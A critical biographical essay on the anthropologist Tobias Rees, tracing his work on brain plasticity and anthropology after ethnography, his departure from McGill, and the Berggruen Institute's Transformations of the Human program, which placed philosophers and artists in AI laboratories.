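# Tobias Rees: from Berkeley anthropology to the Berggruen Institute and AI

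## How did Tobias Rees train, and what did he study first?

Tobias Rees is a German-born anthropologist and philosopher who studies how basic concepts, such as the human, nature and technology, arise and change. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, did his first major research in a Paris brain laboratory, and later turned to artificial intelligence. Short biographies from Quartz and Schmidt Sciences, both titled *Tobias Rees*, omit the years for most of his posts, so several dates below are approximate.

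- Date unknown: a position at the University of Zurich
- By 2008: Assistant Professor at McGill University in Montreal, later Associate Professor and holder of the William Dawson chair
- Late 2010s: Reid Hoffman Professor of Humanities at The New School in New York
- Late 2010s: founding director of Transformations of the Human, a program of the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles
- From 2021: founder and chief executive of ToftH, the independent nonprofit that grew out of that program
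- After ToftH: founder and chief executive of Limn, a studio for philosophy, art and AI
- 2023: Senior Fellow of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences funding program

### Education

According to the Remake Podcast's summary of an interview with him, Rees comes from a farming village in southern Germany, grew up in a home where there were no books and people spoke little, and became interested in philosophy after his grandfather died. By the mid-1990s he was studying anthropology and philosophy in Tübingen. He recalls in his introduction to *Designs for an Anthropology of the Contemporary* (Rabinow, Marcus and colleagues, 2008) that students there read the classics of ethnography in order, from the nineteenth-century evolutionists through Bronisław Malinowski to Clifford Geertz.

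Ethnography is the description of a group's way of life, based on long fieldwork among its members. In Malinowski's model, the researcher stayed in one place for a long time and took part in daily life. Rees later defined ethnography more narrowly in *After Ethnos* (2018), as the fieldwork-based study of a people (*ethnos* in Greek). By that definition, someone can do fieldwork without doing ethnography, and Rees came to describe himself that way.

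By 2002 he was a graduate student at Berkeley, advised by the anthropologist Paul Rabinow. He received his doctorate in anthropology in 2006. In *Being neurologically human today* (2010), he cites his dissertation as *Plastic Reason: An Anthropological Analysis of the Emergence of Adult Cerebral Plasticity in France* and thanks Rabinow and Lawrence Cohen for conversations that shaped his work. He writes in *After Ethnos* that Rabinow was the first to teach him that anthropology is more than ethnography.

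Quartz also credits him with a degree in neurobiology. It probably comes from Paris, where the head of the laboratory he was studying offered him a place in a one-year postgraduate course (a DEA) in neuropharmacology.

### Rabinow and the anthropology of the contemporary

The reading list in Tübingen ended with *Writing Culture*, a 1986 collection of essays on how anthropologists write. Its contributors argued that the conventions of ethnography had distorted how it portrayed its subjects. Ethnographers, they said, described people as having lived the same way for centuries, tied them to one place, and spoke on their behalf. To Rees, then a student, anthropology seemed to end there. If the "premodern" people of the textbooks were partly a product of the writing, it was unclear what an anthropologist should study next.

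Rabinow's answer was what he called the anthropology of the contemporary, the study of new forms of knowledge and practice as they emerge. He had trained under Geertz, who treated a culture as a text for the anthropologist to interpret, but had then broken with him. Fernández de Rota (2023), in *Paul Rabinow y la antropología de lo contemporáneo*, traces the new program to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whom Rabinow met in 1979. Fernández de Rota writes as an insider who belonged to Rabinow's research group in 2009–10 and is openly affectionate towards him.

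In the 1970s Foucault wrote what he called histories of the present. He took something people regarded as given and reconstructed its past to show that it could have turned out otherwise. Rabinow's *French Modern* (1989) applied the method to "the social" and showed how planners, reformers and experts had slowly put together the idea of society as a thing to govern. But the method relied on archives and made no use of fieldwork, and Rabinow wanted to know what an anthropologist could do with it among living people.

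Rabinow found help in Foucault's last work, which starts from problems. A researcher studying madness, for instance, asks how it became an object about which people could make true and false statements, and what made their very different responses to it possible. The researcher therefore adopts none of the existing answers. Foucault had also gone back to ancient philosophy, where a person had to work on his own conduct before he could reach the truth, and Rabinow concluded that the investigator's way of working is part of the investigation.

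An anthropologist who studies a people or a culture assumes it exists before arriving. Rabinow worked among geneticists and biotechnologists, who were changing what counts as life, and he kept running into questions that "culture" and "fieldwork", in their usual senses, didn't help him answer. Researchers who use concepts made for stable groups tend to put new things in old categories. So the anthropologist instead studies the new problem itself, by identifying it, tracing it and naming it.

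An anthropologist of the contemporary asks which elements of a present-day object are old, which are new, and what the combination makes possible. Fernández de Rota illustrates this with a car, an example that goes back to the philosopher Michel Serres. The on-board computer depends on information theory from the 1940s, and the engine on nineteenth-century thermodynamics. The car is contemporary because someone has assembled these parts, not because it is recent.

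Fieldwork under this program happens in places such as laboratories, and Rabinow did his in France, Iceland and the United States. He considered fieldwork a useful technique but did not think it defined the discipline, and his late book on the painter Gerhard Richter involved none. He also wanted researchers to develop their questions and concepts together, whereas Geertz had divided up the work and compared results afterwards. In 2004, Rabinow and two of his former doctoral students, Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff, founded a collaborative for this purpose, which lasted until 2017 or 2018.

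### The conversations with George Marcus

Rees's first book began with an objection to this program. In 2002 Rabinow sent him a draft essay by George Marcus, an editor of *Writing Culture*, who had read Rabinow's forthcoming *Anthropos Today* and thought it went too far. Rees proposed that the two men talk it through. They met at Rice University in Houston in April 2004, and James Faubion, an anthropologist there, joined some of the sessions. Rabinow and colleagues published the dialogues in 2008.

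Marcus agreed that anthropology had changed its subject, but he worried about its method and about the discipline as a community. Classic ethnography had depended on slow work. Ethnographers spent years in one place, learned a difficult language, and built up knowledge gradually, and their colleagues could judge the result by those standards. An anthropologist who studies events as they unfold loses the stable setting that made this method work. Marcus wanted to revise the old concepts but keep them, because they connect past work with present work and hold the discipline's separate camps together. He kept asking Rabinow how anyone could teach the new approach to students or to uneasy colleagues.

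Rabinow replied that anthropology cannot enter new terrain with concepts made for the old, and that Marcus's attachment to culture and participant observation was somewhat nostalgic. They agreed most about teaching. Both thought that the right training for this kind of work did not yet exist, and they took as a model the architect's design studio, where people try out concepts, criticize them and leave them unfinished for others. Marcus's question about standards is harder to answer. If every new problem calls for new concepts, it is difficult to say what would count as getting a concept wrong, and the design studio does not settle that.

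Rees moderated the dialogues and wrote the book's introduction and afterword. His introduction places *Writing Culture* at the meeting point of the political movements of the 1960s, Geertz's idea of culture as text, and French theory. He summed up the dispute most concisely when he opened the first dialogue by observing that anthropologists were studying timely phenomena "with tools developed to study people out of time". In a review titled *Designs for an Anthropology of the Contemporary*, Massard-Vincent (2009) credits him with initiating the conversations and describes his role in them as that of a naive but rigorous junior. On its page for the book, Duke University Press chose to quote Noel Salazar, who recommended it to students "feeling lost in the forest of anthropological approaches".

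### *Plastic Reason*

While these conversations were going on, Rees was trying out the method. He had gone to Paris in early 2002 to find out why biotechnology had come so late to France, and spent weeks trying unsuccessfully to get a place in a biotechnology center. Then Alain Prochiantz, who ran a laboratory on the development and evolution of the nervous system at the École Normale Supérieure, offered to train him in laboratory work. Rees admits in *Plastic Reason* (2016), the book that grew out of his dissertation, that he had never read an article about the brain. He learned to dissect brains, to recognize neurons from different regions by their shape, and to grow them in culture. It took him about seven months to understand what his subject was.

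Rees studied a dispute over whether the adult brain keeps forming new structure. It began in the late 1980s with research on homeotic genes, which direct the formation of the basic body plan in the embryo. These genes code for homeoproteins, which control which stretches of DNA become active and when. Prochiantz and Alain Joliot, then a graduate student, observed that homeoproteins seemed to move between cells in laboratory cultures, and that this seemed to make even mature neurons sprout. They also found homeoproteins in the adult human brain. They suggested that a "silent embryogenesis" might continue there throughout life.

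Their colleagues had reasons to laugh at this. Biologists held that each cell acts on the genetic information in its own nucleus, and that proteins of this type stay in the nucleus and break down if they leave it. Since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in the 1890s, anatomists had described the adult nervous system as fixed, with no new neurons and hardly any change in the connections. Communication at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, could vary, and most twentieth-century neuroscientists looked there to explain memory and learning. Prochiantz's laboratory lost its collaborators. Rees thinks it survived only because the French state paid researchers whatever they worked on.

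Then two research groups reported new neurons in adults, one in shrews in 1997 and the other in humans in 1998. Prochiantz became a celebrity, and the quarrel in Paris flared up again. Rees considers the reports decisive evidence that some embryonic processes continue in adults. They made Prochiantz's own mechanism, the movement of homeoproteins between cells, conceivable but did not establish it, and many of his French colleagues went on calling it impossible. Rees interviewed some of these opponents, but he was learning the science in Prochiantz's lab, and he tells the story largely from Prochiantz's side.

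Rees's most striking observations, reported in the 2010 article, come from a few days in April 2003. Philippe Ascher, an electrophysiologist, sat among computers with power cords hanging over his shoulders and told him that the adult brain "is already wired". Three days later Christo Goridis, a neurochemist, paced a corridor with mechanical steps, smoking, and explained that humans are chemical machines whose character is largely finished at 25. The next day Prochiantz ran out of his office and shouted at Rees that he himself was not coherent and did not need a psychoanalysis. He seems to have feared that Rees would turn him into a consistent person. In a public lecture, Prochiantz also argued from his science that a brain that constantly renews itself leaves no room for a coherent ego.

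Rees concluded that each of the three scientists was living out his theory of the brain. They used their science to guide how they lived, although the sociologist Max Weber, quoting Tolstoy, had called science meaningless because it cannot tell us how to live. Rees argued that a conception of the brain limits how the people who believe in it can understand themselves and gives them the vocabulary for doing so. He also wondered whether neuroscientists had rejected plasticity less for scientific reasons than because it threatened a way of being human.

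The evidence for this is slight. Rees grants that each incident alone is little more than an anecdote, and he was searching his memory for a matching scene with Prochiantz when he found one. He cites other researchers who suffered for similar findings, among them Joseph Altman, who reported new neurons in adult mice in the 1960s and did not get tenure at MIT. Such cases show how fiercely the field defended the idea of a fixed brain, but not whether its motive was ethical or scientists were simply protecting a well-supported result.

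Rees is more convincing on how new concepts arise. He argues that the elements of a body of knowledge change all the time, mostly in small ways that nobody notices, and that occasionally a change affects an element that organizes the rest. In his view, the belief that the adult brain is fixed was such an element. Once it gave way, some central topics became marginal and some marginal ones became central, with no clean break between before and after. He disagreed with early readers who took the article for a story about a paradigm shift, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for a revolution in which one framework replaces another. He even doubted that neuroscience had ever gone through a definitive rupture, a word he used much more freely when he later wrote about AI.

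Other doubts about the work are known from Rees's replies to them. One was that he had based large claims about humanity on a single marginal laboratory. He replied that Prochiantz had not stayed marginal, citing Prochiantz's election to the Collège de France in 2006. A peer reviewer objected that cybernetics, the mid-century science of feedback and control, already described the brain as flexible. Rees answered that its theorists had asked how an unchanging structure could produce memory, which differs from the idea of a structure that keeps growing. He also warned against seeing plasticity as liberating, since it can become a duty to be flexible, much like the one employers and politicians were promoting in the same years.

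The praise on University of California Press's page for *Plastic Reason* is an endorsement from Stefan Helmreich, an anthropologist at MIT, who admired how Rees shows science taking shape "in rhetoric, debate, and practice". Helmreich is also among the people with whom Rees discussed the manuscript of his next book. He calls *Plastic Reason* an ethnography, a word Rees used for his own research in 2010 but had given up by 2018.

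Rees remembered Paris for the period when the old picture of the brain had failed and no new one had settled. He told Vanessa Rampton, a philosopher at ETH Zurich, that the brain had stopped being a neurochemical machine in less than ten years, and that nobody yet knew how to think of it instead. He began to ask whether the concepts anthropologists relied on, such as culture, society and the human, could become outdated as quickly as those that had held a whole science together.

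## What did he argue at McGill, and why did he leave the university?

Rees pursued these doubts at McGill, where he taught until 2016, mostly from outside the anthropology department. He was an associate professor in Social Studies of Medicine, in the Faculty of Medicine. In 2009 ASA's *Annals*, a directory of anthropologists, listed him as only an associate member of the anthropology department. McGill University's *Tobias Rees, Ph.D* lists his main subjects as neurobiology, global health, the microbiome and immunology. Quartz gives neither a title nor a department for his position in Zurich.

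Quartz also calls him "William Dawson chair", and Rees writes that he gave up an "endowed chair", presumably the same one. According to McGill University's *Internal Awards*, the university created the William Dawson Scholars in 2000 to recognize outstanding researchers on its own staff, and the yearly salary supplement and research allowance together cannot exceed $25,000. Under McGill University's *William Dawson Scholar* rules, the award is only for assistant and associate professors, normally within ten years of their doctorate. It lasts five years and can be renewed once. People at McGill do call it a chair, as the anthropology department did when it congratulated another professor (McGill University, 2021). But the award supplements an ordinary post, and the rules mention no endowment.

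### The argument of *After Ethnos*

Rees got the idea for *After Ethnos* one winter day in Montreal, when five members of his circle kept insisting that he explain the difference between ethnography and fieldwork. He had already published an article in 2010 with "Beyond Society and Culture" in its title, and the book turns that phrase into an argument about anthropology as a whole.

For most of the twentieth century, anthropologists assumed that doing anthropology meant doing ethnography. Rees tries to show that this was a historical accident. A German statistician, Gerhard Normann, was probably the first to use the word "ethnography", in the late eighteenth century, for a branch of political geography. A hundred years later it meant collecting or interpreting artifacts. In 1898 the zoologist Alfred Haddon led an expedition to the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. One of its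 members, the physician W. H. R. Rivers, asked the islanders about their relatives to see whether color blindness ran in families, and discovered their rich vocabulary for kinship. Later work in southern India convinced him that kinship organized all of social life, which no one could study by moving from island to island. In 1922 Malinowski made long fieldwork among a single people the standard method. Rees reasons that if anthropologists have equated anthropology with ethnography for only about a century, they can also separate them.

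In Rees's account, ethnographers never really asked what a human being is, because they thought they knew. Social anthropologists took humans to be social beings, and cultural anthropologists took them to be beings who give meaning to things. Both then travelled the world to record the forms that society or culture can take. They were using society and culture to explain society and culture, so the result was never in doubt. Rees asks whether avian flu is a cultural category, or the Internet a social fact. He ends the book with a mock dictionary of unattributed stock sentences from other anthropologists, such as "Human nature is fundamentally political".

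He then dates these answers. Johann Gottfried Herder, he writes, first used "culture" to describe the place of humans in the world in the late 1770s. "Society" in its present sense took shape between Montesquieu in the eighteenth century and Émile Durkheim in the 1890s. During that period, French statisticians found that the part of society people were born into largely determined their schooling, marriages and diseases. Rees sees a more general concept behind both, "the human", supposedly the same in every time and place. He finds an early version in a 1755 article for the *Encyclopédie*, in which Denis Diderot calls the human the term from which everything must start and to which everything must return. Rees means that although people lived in groups before the eighteenth century, nobody thought of those groups as societies.

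If there was a time before these concepts, there could be a time after them, and an anthropologist could look for signs of it. That possibility is hard to dispute, but we cannot judge whether a concept is true by its age. Rees relies on this distinction when he criticizes the philosopher Bruno Latour for writing that microbes did not exist before Louis Pasteur. Rees replies that they did not exist *for humans*. By the same reasoning, people may have been social beings long before anyone described them that way. Rees's history gives reasons to question the old concepts, but only actual cases could show that they fail.

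### What fieldwork is for

Fieldwork is supposed to supply the cases. Rees calls it a "derailment machine" that produces a question the researcher could not have asked before. Other ethnographers also value the disorientation of discovering that their hosts' assumptions differ from their own, but they then go on to learn those assumptions. Rees wants the disorientation without that next step. *Notes on Fieldwork After Ethnos*, a UC San Diego account of a talk he gave in Irvine some years before the book came out, compares two researchers who go to Russian cities. One studies what neoliberalism does to the culture there, while the other tries to find out whether "neoliberalism" is the right word for what is happening.

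One of the book's examples is bird flu, a virus that jumps between species and has connected poultry farms, migration routes, nesting grounds, regulated rivers, veterinarians, public health offices and drug companies. Hardly anyone had thought of the birds' routes and the drug companies as related. Nobody designed the connection, and it makes little sense to call the connection either natural or cultural. Rees calls such a grouping an assemblage, a word he takes from Michel Serres's remark about the car. A fieldworker can follow each element separately and watch what happens when a new one arrives.

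World health is an example of why he prefers this to looking for sharp breaks. From the late 1940s to the late 1990s, it rested on the old idea that humanity is a family of nations, each with a government responsible for its own people, and the World Health Organization was at its center. Then private foundations such as the Gates Foundation and new public-private partnerships began to speak of "global" health. The older institutions survived but lost their central place, a change that a researcher would miss by asking only whether one system had replaced another.

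Both examples clarify the approach without testing it. Rees lists the elements of bird flu but doesn't recount a moment in the field when someone's concepts failed, so the reader has to trust that fieldwork would produce the surprise. *Plastic Reason*, which describes his own confusion in Paris, is better evidence for the method than anything in *After Ethnos*.

### What the critics said

The audience in Irvine questioned whether Rees's approach was new, an objection that later reviewers took further. Researchers in science and technology studies thought they were already working this way, and almost nobody in the room, speakers included, had a post in an anthropology department. Others thought Rees was criticizing an outdated kind of anthropology, because many ethnographers now study practices and no longer assume a bounded people. In the History of Anthropology Review, Rodrigo Salido Moulinié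 points out that anthropologists as different as Franz Boas and A. R. Radcliffe-Brown were already challenging the standard ideas of culture and society in the 1930s. He adds that Rees leaves out archaeology, linguistic anthropology and most traditions outside North America.

Rees presents the book as an attempt to draw attention to research that others have been doing since the late 1990s, and he says that not all anthropology is "after ethnos". This answers the complaint about novelty but not the one about his target, because his case for leaving ethnography behind depends on defining it as the study of a people.

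Salido Moulinié's other main objection is to Rees's professed "disrespect" for theory. Rees uses "theory" to mean a scheme whose users claim to know in advance what they will find. Salido Moulinié replies that no fieldworker can record everything, and that people need simplifications to know where to look. He compares a researcher without them to Funes, the Borges character who remembers every detail and therefore cannot think. Elsewhere in the book, Rees accepts abstractions as long as nobody mistakes them for the real thing, which concedes most of the point. Rees also asks whether one could distinguish "theory" from "the theoretical", but doesn't answer.

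Shaheed Tayob, in Allegra Lab's *#Review* of October 2019, admires the book but distrusts its reliance on surprise. A racist, he writes, may be surprised by a black woman's intelligence without discovering anything. Rees would presumably reply that the racist should question his own categories, since Rees wants fieldworkers to put theirs at risk. But he gives no rule for distinguishing a surprise that reveals something about the world from one that reveals only the observer's ignorance. Marcus had found much the same gap in Rabinow's program. Tayob also objects that Rees treats the spread of the European idea of the human as a story about concepts, when it was also a story of conquest. Rees does cite critics of colonialism such as Frantz Fanon and Edward Said, but he uses them to argue against placing distant peoples in the past, and conquest hardly figures in his history.

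### The human, nature and the machine

In *After Ethnos*, Rees refuses to replace the concepts he takes apart. He faults Michel Foucault and Louis Althusser for abandoning "the human" and then installing a new foundation. When a senior colleague asked what one was supposed to *do* with this kind of anthropology, he answered that it was a refusal to be useful. In an essay for Quartz, written after he had begun working with technology companies, he writes instead that the old concept of the human cannot help people navigate the world they now live in, and that they need new ones.

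Rees dates the change in his thinking to around 2013, when he first recognized that the modern concept of the human "fails us". This concept holds that humans are more than nature and different from machines because only humans have intelligence. In his account, it arose in Europe in the 1630s, when reports of unfamiliar peoples made philosophers wonder what all humans had in common. It let them deny the clergy any special authority, since everyone could think, and treat nature as matter that moves by mechanical laws, since nature could not think. He told Nils Gilman, an editor at the magazine *Noema*, that René Descartes and Thomas Hobbes were the prime examples. The concepts of art, culture, society, history and politics rest on the same assumption, he argues, since each names something that humans have and nature lacks.

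In the introduction to *After Ethnos*, Rees says the concept of "the human" took shape between the 1630s and the 1830s, but in the second chapter he calls it about 250 years old. These dates are compatible if the concept took two centuries to settle. Tayob objects, more seriously, that Rees warns against dividing history into a clean before and after, yet his own account seems to need such a division. Tayob cites *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, a twelfth-century philosophical tale by Ibn Tufayl that already draws a fundamental line between humans and animals.

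The idea that reason sets humans apart is older than the 1630s. Aristotle held that humans alone among the animals have *logos*, which means both speech and reason, and medieval scholars made "rational animal" their standard definition of the human. But a rational animal was still an animal, and angels were thought to have intellects too. Descartes changed the picture of everything else by taking mind out of nature and treating animals as machines. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever someone said to it. The 1630s therefore fit the claim that humans are "other than machines" much better than the claim that they are "more than nature". Hobbes is a poor example for either the date or the contrast with machines, since his major political works came after the 1630s and he opened *Leviathan* by likening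 the heart to a spring and the nerves to strings.

Apart from AI, Rees's favorite evidence that the concept is failing is the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. While he was at McGill, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research made him a fellow of its program on humans and the microbiome. Jezer-Morton reports in *Tobias Rees named CIFAR Fellow* that the institute wanted an anthropologist who could say what it would mean to think of a person as a composite of human and microbial cells. In a 2018 essay in *PLOS Biology*, Rees and two biologists, Thomas Bosch and Angela Douglas, argued that microbiome research unsettles three biological accounts of the individual self, one based on the immune system, one on the brain and one on the genome.

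Rees makes a bolder claim in his popular writing. He says in Quartz that most of the brain's neurotransmitters come from gut bacteria, and he told Gilman that what Gilman eats will therefore produce his state of mind. This overstates the biology. Neurons make their own neurotransmitters. The gut does produce most of the body's serotonin, but largely in human cells, and very little of it reaches the brain. The institute's wording, that behavior and emotion depend "partly" on bacterial products, is safer.

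Even the safer version only makes the boundary of the body hard to draw. It doesn't undermine the belief that reason sets humans apart. People who held that belief already knew that thinking depends on things that do not think, such as oxygen and food. To undermine it, Rees would have to show that something other than a human can reason, and for this he turned to machines.

### Leaving the university

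Rees came to see AI, microbiome research and synthetic biology as laboratories in which people were reinventing the human without realizing it. In Quartz he writes that when he told his colleagues this, many found it an "unbearable provocation". They wondered what the arts were good for if humans were no more than nature or machines. He replied that the best way to defend the human was to reinvent it, and they dismissed the idea. The engineers he approached were absorbed in their own problems and had little interest in what he "desperately, and clumsily" called the philosophical stakes of their work. He describes what followed as one of the biggest crises of his adult life. The university, which he had loved and called home, now seemed to him part of the problem. In 2016 he decided to give up his chair and leave, more than a year before Nicolas Berggruen offered him a program of his own.

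This account comes only from Rees, in an essay calling for a new kind of school, and portraying the university as unable to change helps his case. His own book complicates the account, because the critics it describes, though often furious, were not simply protecting the arts. They asked whether he was a neoliberal, and whether his emphasis on thought brought back nineteenth-century elitism and colonialism. He came to believe that his vocabulary was partly to blame, often taped their objections, and built the book around them. Academics in California, Copenhagen, New York and Zurich organized discussions of the manuscript. McGill's head of research, Rose Goldstein, had praised him as "one of McGill's foremost thought innovators" when he won the fellowship.

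This suggests that he met with more interest than the essay conveys, though it doesn't show that a university would have let him combine philosophy, art and engineering in the way he wanted. His break with academia was also incomplete, since he held the Reid Hoffman professorship at The New School while running the Berggruen program.

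## What did his Berggruen program do inside AI companies?

The investor Nicolas Berggruen founded the Berggruen Institute in 2010 as a think tank on political, economic and social institutions. A little more than a year after Rees decided to leave the university, Berggruen offered him a small experimental program there, which became Transformations of the Human, or ToftH. In spring 2018, Rees began calling AI and biotechnology labs to suggest they take on philosophers and artists to work alongside their engineers. He writes in Quartz that he told the labs they were at the center of a philosophical event on the scale of the Renaissance or the Scientific Revolution.

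He held two other appointments in these years. One was the Reid Hoffman professorship at The New School, named for the LinkedIn co-founder who also became ToftH's most prominent backer. Biographies from 2019 and 2020 list Rees in the post but give no starting year. The Berggruen Institute places it at The New School for Social Research, while the American Academy of Arts and Sciences places it at Parsons, the university's design school, and treats it as over by the time he founded the independent ToftH in 2021. The Berggruen Institute's much later event notice, *Neither Human nor Machine*, still lists him in the post, but it repeats the wording of the old biography, so it is probably out of date.

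His other appointment was a residency at the Rockefeller Foundation in 2019–2020. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Tobias Rees Selected as a Rockefeller Foundation Resident*, his job was to help the foundation plan a program on AI and society.

### How a placement worked

ToftH's research fellowships lasted three years, subject to yearly review. Most of the fellows had recent doctorates in philosophy or anthropology, and they were supposed to spend every day in a laboratory with its engineers. They were to "discover philosophical questions" in the engineers' ordinary work, by which the program meant moments when engineers were unknowingly changing what it means to be human. The Berggruen Institute named the first six when it announced its 2018–2019 fellows.

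| Fellow | Background | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Browning | Philosophy, The New School | Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, MIT |
| Joseph Lemelin | Philosophy, The New School | Facebook AI Research at New York University (NYU) |
| Francis McKay | Anthropology, University of Chicago | AI4ALL, Stanford |
| David Platzer | Medical anthropology, Johns Hopkins | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley |
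| Nicole Rigillo | Anthropology, McGill and Edinburgh | Element AI, Montreal |
| Julianne Yip | Medical anthropology, McGill (doctoral candidate) | MIT Media Lab |

Four of the six fellows came from universities where Rees had taught. In *After Ethnos*, he had objected that ethnographers could never be surprised by what they found, and the fellows' instructions are open to the same objection. A fellow sent to collect instances of "the transformation of the human" is in a similar position, because the program already assumes that a transformation is under way. McKay told an interviewer that he didn't want to presuppose what effect AI was having, but then described the institute's question as how AI "is transforming" the classic concepts of anthropology.

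### Jacob Browning's fellowship

Browning's placement is the best documented. The Templeton World Charity Foundation granted the institute $226,667 for the fellowships from February 2019 to February 2022, with Rees as project director. Browning was the first fellow the foundation supported. The institute named no other outside funder for the research fellows in its announcements, so it presumably paid for the rest itself.

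The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Transformations of the Human* gives Browning's question as "What would it mean to program a computer that cares?" It was a natural question for Browning, who had co-edited a book of essays on John Haugeland, a philosopher who argued that computers understand nothing because nothing matters to them. Browning was to observe engineers at MIT and NYU as they programmed and record how they talked about caring, including the ideas they rejected as technically unfeasible. The foundation hoped to collect such answers over several years and track how laboratories change concepts such as creativity, personality and caring.

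The institute had announced a place for Browning in MIT's computer science laboratory. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Browning, 2024) instead lists a 2019 visit to MIT's brain and cognitive science department, followed by a postdoctoral post at NYU's Center for Data Science until 2021. The Berggruen Institute reported that at NYU he joined the laboratory of Yann LeCun, a professor there who was also Facebook's chief AI scientist. Browning stayed at NYU as a visiting scientist until 2024, after his fellowship had ended.

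Browning's publication list includes no study of how engineers talk about caring. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Browning, 2025) lists thirteen peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. Four are about AI, and most of the others are about Kant or the history of theories of perception. He wrote one of the AI papers with LeCun, on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a computer has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The test's designers had thought that only a machine with common sense could pass. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, did pass, and Browning and LeCun concluded that the test had measured little besides skill with language.

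The two also wrote three essays for *Noema*, the institute's magazine. In one, from August 2022, they argued that a system trained on words alone "will never approximate human understanding". They made this prediction shortly before the release of ChatGPT, about much weaker systems than today's. In his own paper, *Personhood and AI* (2023), Browning argued that language models are not persons because they do not answer for what they say the way a person must.

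These conclusions are hard to reconcile with the program's premise. Rees had written in Quartz that machines with neural networks already "think and reason", so the old line between humans and machines was untenable. Browning spent years working with a leading AI researcher and drew a new line, based on caring and responsibility instead of intelligence. The fellowship evidently left him free to disagree, and it led to serious joint work between a philosopher and an engineer. The program also aimed to make its questions part of AI design, but neither Browning nor his funders report that anyone built a system differently because of him.

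The arrangement was not entirely new. In his *APA Member Interview* (2025) on the Blog of the APA, Browning praises an older generation of philosophers of AI, including Haugeland, Margaret Boden, Aaron Sloman and Brian Cantwell Smith, many of whom had worked in research teams on concrete projects.

### Which placements can be confirmed

In 2019, Rees wrote that the program had philosophy and art teams at Element AI, Facebook and Google and in AI laboratories at MIT, Berkeley and Stanford. He added that its researchers talked regularly with DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Templeton and Browning both confirm the work at MIT, although only the program seems to have reported Yip's place at the Media Lab.

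The Facebook placement was really at a university. The Berggruen Institute later described Lemelin simply as a fellow at NYU in *Joseph Lemelin*, and Browning lists no post at the company. Their connection to Facebook was through LeCun. Their joint papers show that the connection was real, but they worked in his university laboratory rather than with the company's product teams.

The only Stanford placement the institute named was at AI4ALL, a nonprofit rather than a research laboratory, which tries to make the field of AI more diverse. AI4ALL confirmed the placement in *Meet the AI4ALL Team*, Poon's interview with the fellow, McKay. McKay said that he, the institute and AI4ALL all had different goals. AI4ALL wanted to learn more about the underrepresented groups it served and which of them might benefit from education programs, while McKay was interested in ethics and mental health. A host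 could evidently take a fellow without sharing Rees's interest in the concept of the human.

For Berkeley, Humanities Futures' *David Platzer* confirms that Platzer had a fellowship but does not mention a laboratory. Evidence for Element AI comes from the Berggruen Institute's *Nicole Rigillo*, which reports that Rigillo studied explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can follow, and published an essay on it in *Noema*, where Rees was the art and philosophy editor.

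The evidence for placements is weakest at Google. The full headline of Quartz's *Why tech companies need philosophers* adds "and how I convinced Google to hire them", yet none of the six original fellows went to Google. In the text, Rees writes only that the program had "placed" people there. The first identifiable placement appears in the Berggruen Institute's *Transformations of the Human (ToftH)*, a review of the program's activities in 2020. Two unnamed researchers were working with engineers on the "everyday robot" project at X, Google's laboratory for experimental technology, and Rees had joined the project's advisory board. They were asking whether an AI could learn through a body, as a physical thing among other things. The question was more specific than most that ToftH announced, but Google does not seem to have reported what came of it. There is also no sign that Google paid the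 researchers a salary.

### The artists

ToftH introduced its first ten artist fellows in February 2020, during the Frieze art fair in Los Angeles. They were the sculptor Pierre Huyghe, the filmmaker Kahlil Joseph, the painter Rob Reynolds, and Stephanie Dinkins, Anicka Yi, Martine Syms, Ian Cheng, Agnieszka Kurant, Mara Eagle and Nancy Baker Cahill. The artists joined scientists, engineers and philosophers in the program's working groups, and the institute commissioned works from them to start its own art collection.

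The Berggruen Institute described most of their plans. Dinkins was building a "data trust" that would store data in synthetically produced bacteria. Yi planned robots with their own microbiome that would navigate by smell or hearing. Syms wanted to examine what it could mean to translate Blackness into data points and pixels, at a time when facial recognition threatened to worsen discrimination. Other projects followed Rees's ideas closely. Joseph, for example, planned to film situations that no longer fit the modern concept of the human.

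The Berggruen Institute said in *Transformations of the Human (ToftH) Announces Its Inaugural Cohort of Artist Fellows* that it designed the fellowship to place artists in AI and biotechnology laboratories. It did not say which laboratory any of the ten would join. Baker Cahill had recently made work at Facebook in Los Angeles, but LA Weekly reported that she did it through Facebook's own artist residency.

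The most visible result was *Uncanny Valley*, an exhibition about AI at San Francisco's de Young Museum, which the museum extended into June 2021 because of the pandemic. It included five of the fellows: Cheng, Dinkins, Huyghe, Kurant and Syms. The institute says the idea for the show came from a ToftH working group. It also helped pay for the catalogue, which contains essays by Rees and the philosopher Yuk Hui, and a timeline of AI by Browning and the artist Philipp Schmitt.

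The art world took more notice of ToftH than the technology press did. The Berggruen Institute's *Transformations of the Human Program (ToftH) Receives Recognition* reports that Hans Ulrich Obrist, director of the Serpentine gallery in London, singled out the program for putting artists and philosophers into technological settings.

### ToftH School

Rees had ended his Quartz essay by calling for a new school like the Bauhaus, the German school that joined art, craft and design in the 1920s, but with technology at its center. He thought the technology schools that donors were then funding kept the old division between the arts and engineering.

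He got the chance to try it in autumn 2021, when ToftH left the institute and became an independent nonprofit, with support from the institute and from Hoffman, whom the institute described as a board member. ToftH set up its headquarters in Berkeley and welcomed its first students on December 1. The school had offered up to twelve places, and each student received a $40,000 stipend for the seven-month course.

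The course began with the history of the concepts of the human, nature and technology, and compared Western and Eastern philosophies. Students then looked at how fields such as AI, synthetic biology and neurotechnology disturb those concepts. Next they worked in labs, where they were to design technologies as "philosophical interventions" that would give people new concepts to live by. The Berggruen Institute promised in *Transformations of the Human (ToftH) Launches a Pilot Project* that the course would end with an internship alongside ToftH researchers at "client sites like Google and Facebook". The guest lecturers included LeCun, Hoffman, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the philosopher Cantwell Smith, whom Browning admires.

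The first course was due to finish in June 2022. A later biography of Rees describes the school as short-lived, but there seems to be no public account of when or why it closed, or of what the students built. The Org, a website of company profiles, lists Rees as chief executive of a "ToftH Research Corporation" around 2024, so something under that name may have outlasted the school. This is weak evidence, though, because the same profile credits him with a professorship at Berkeley, where he was a doctoral student.

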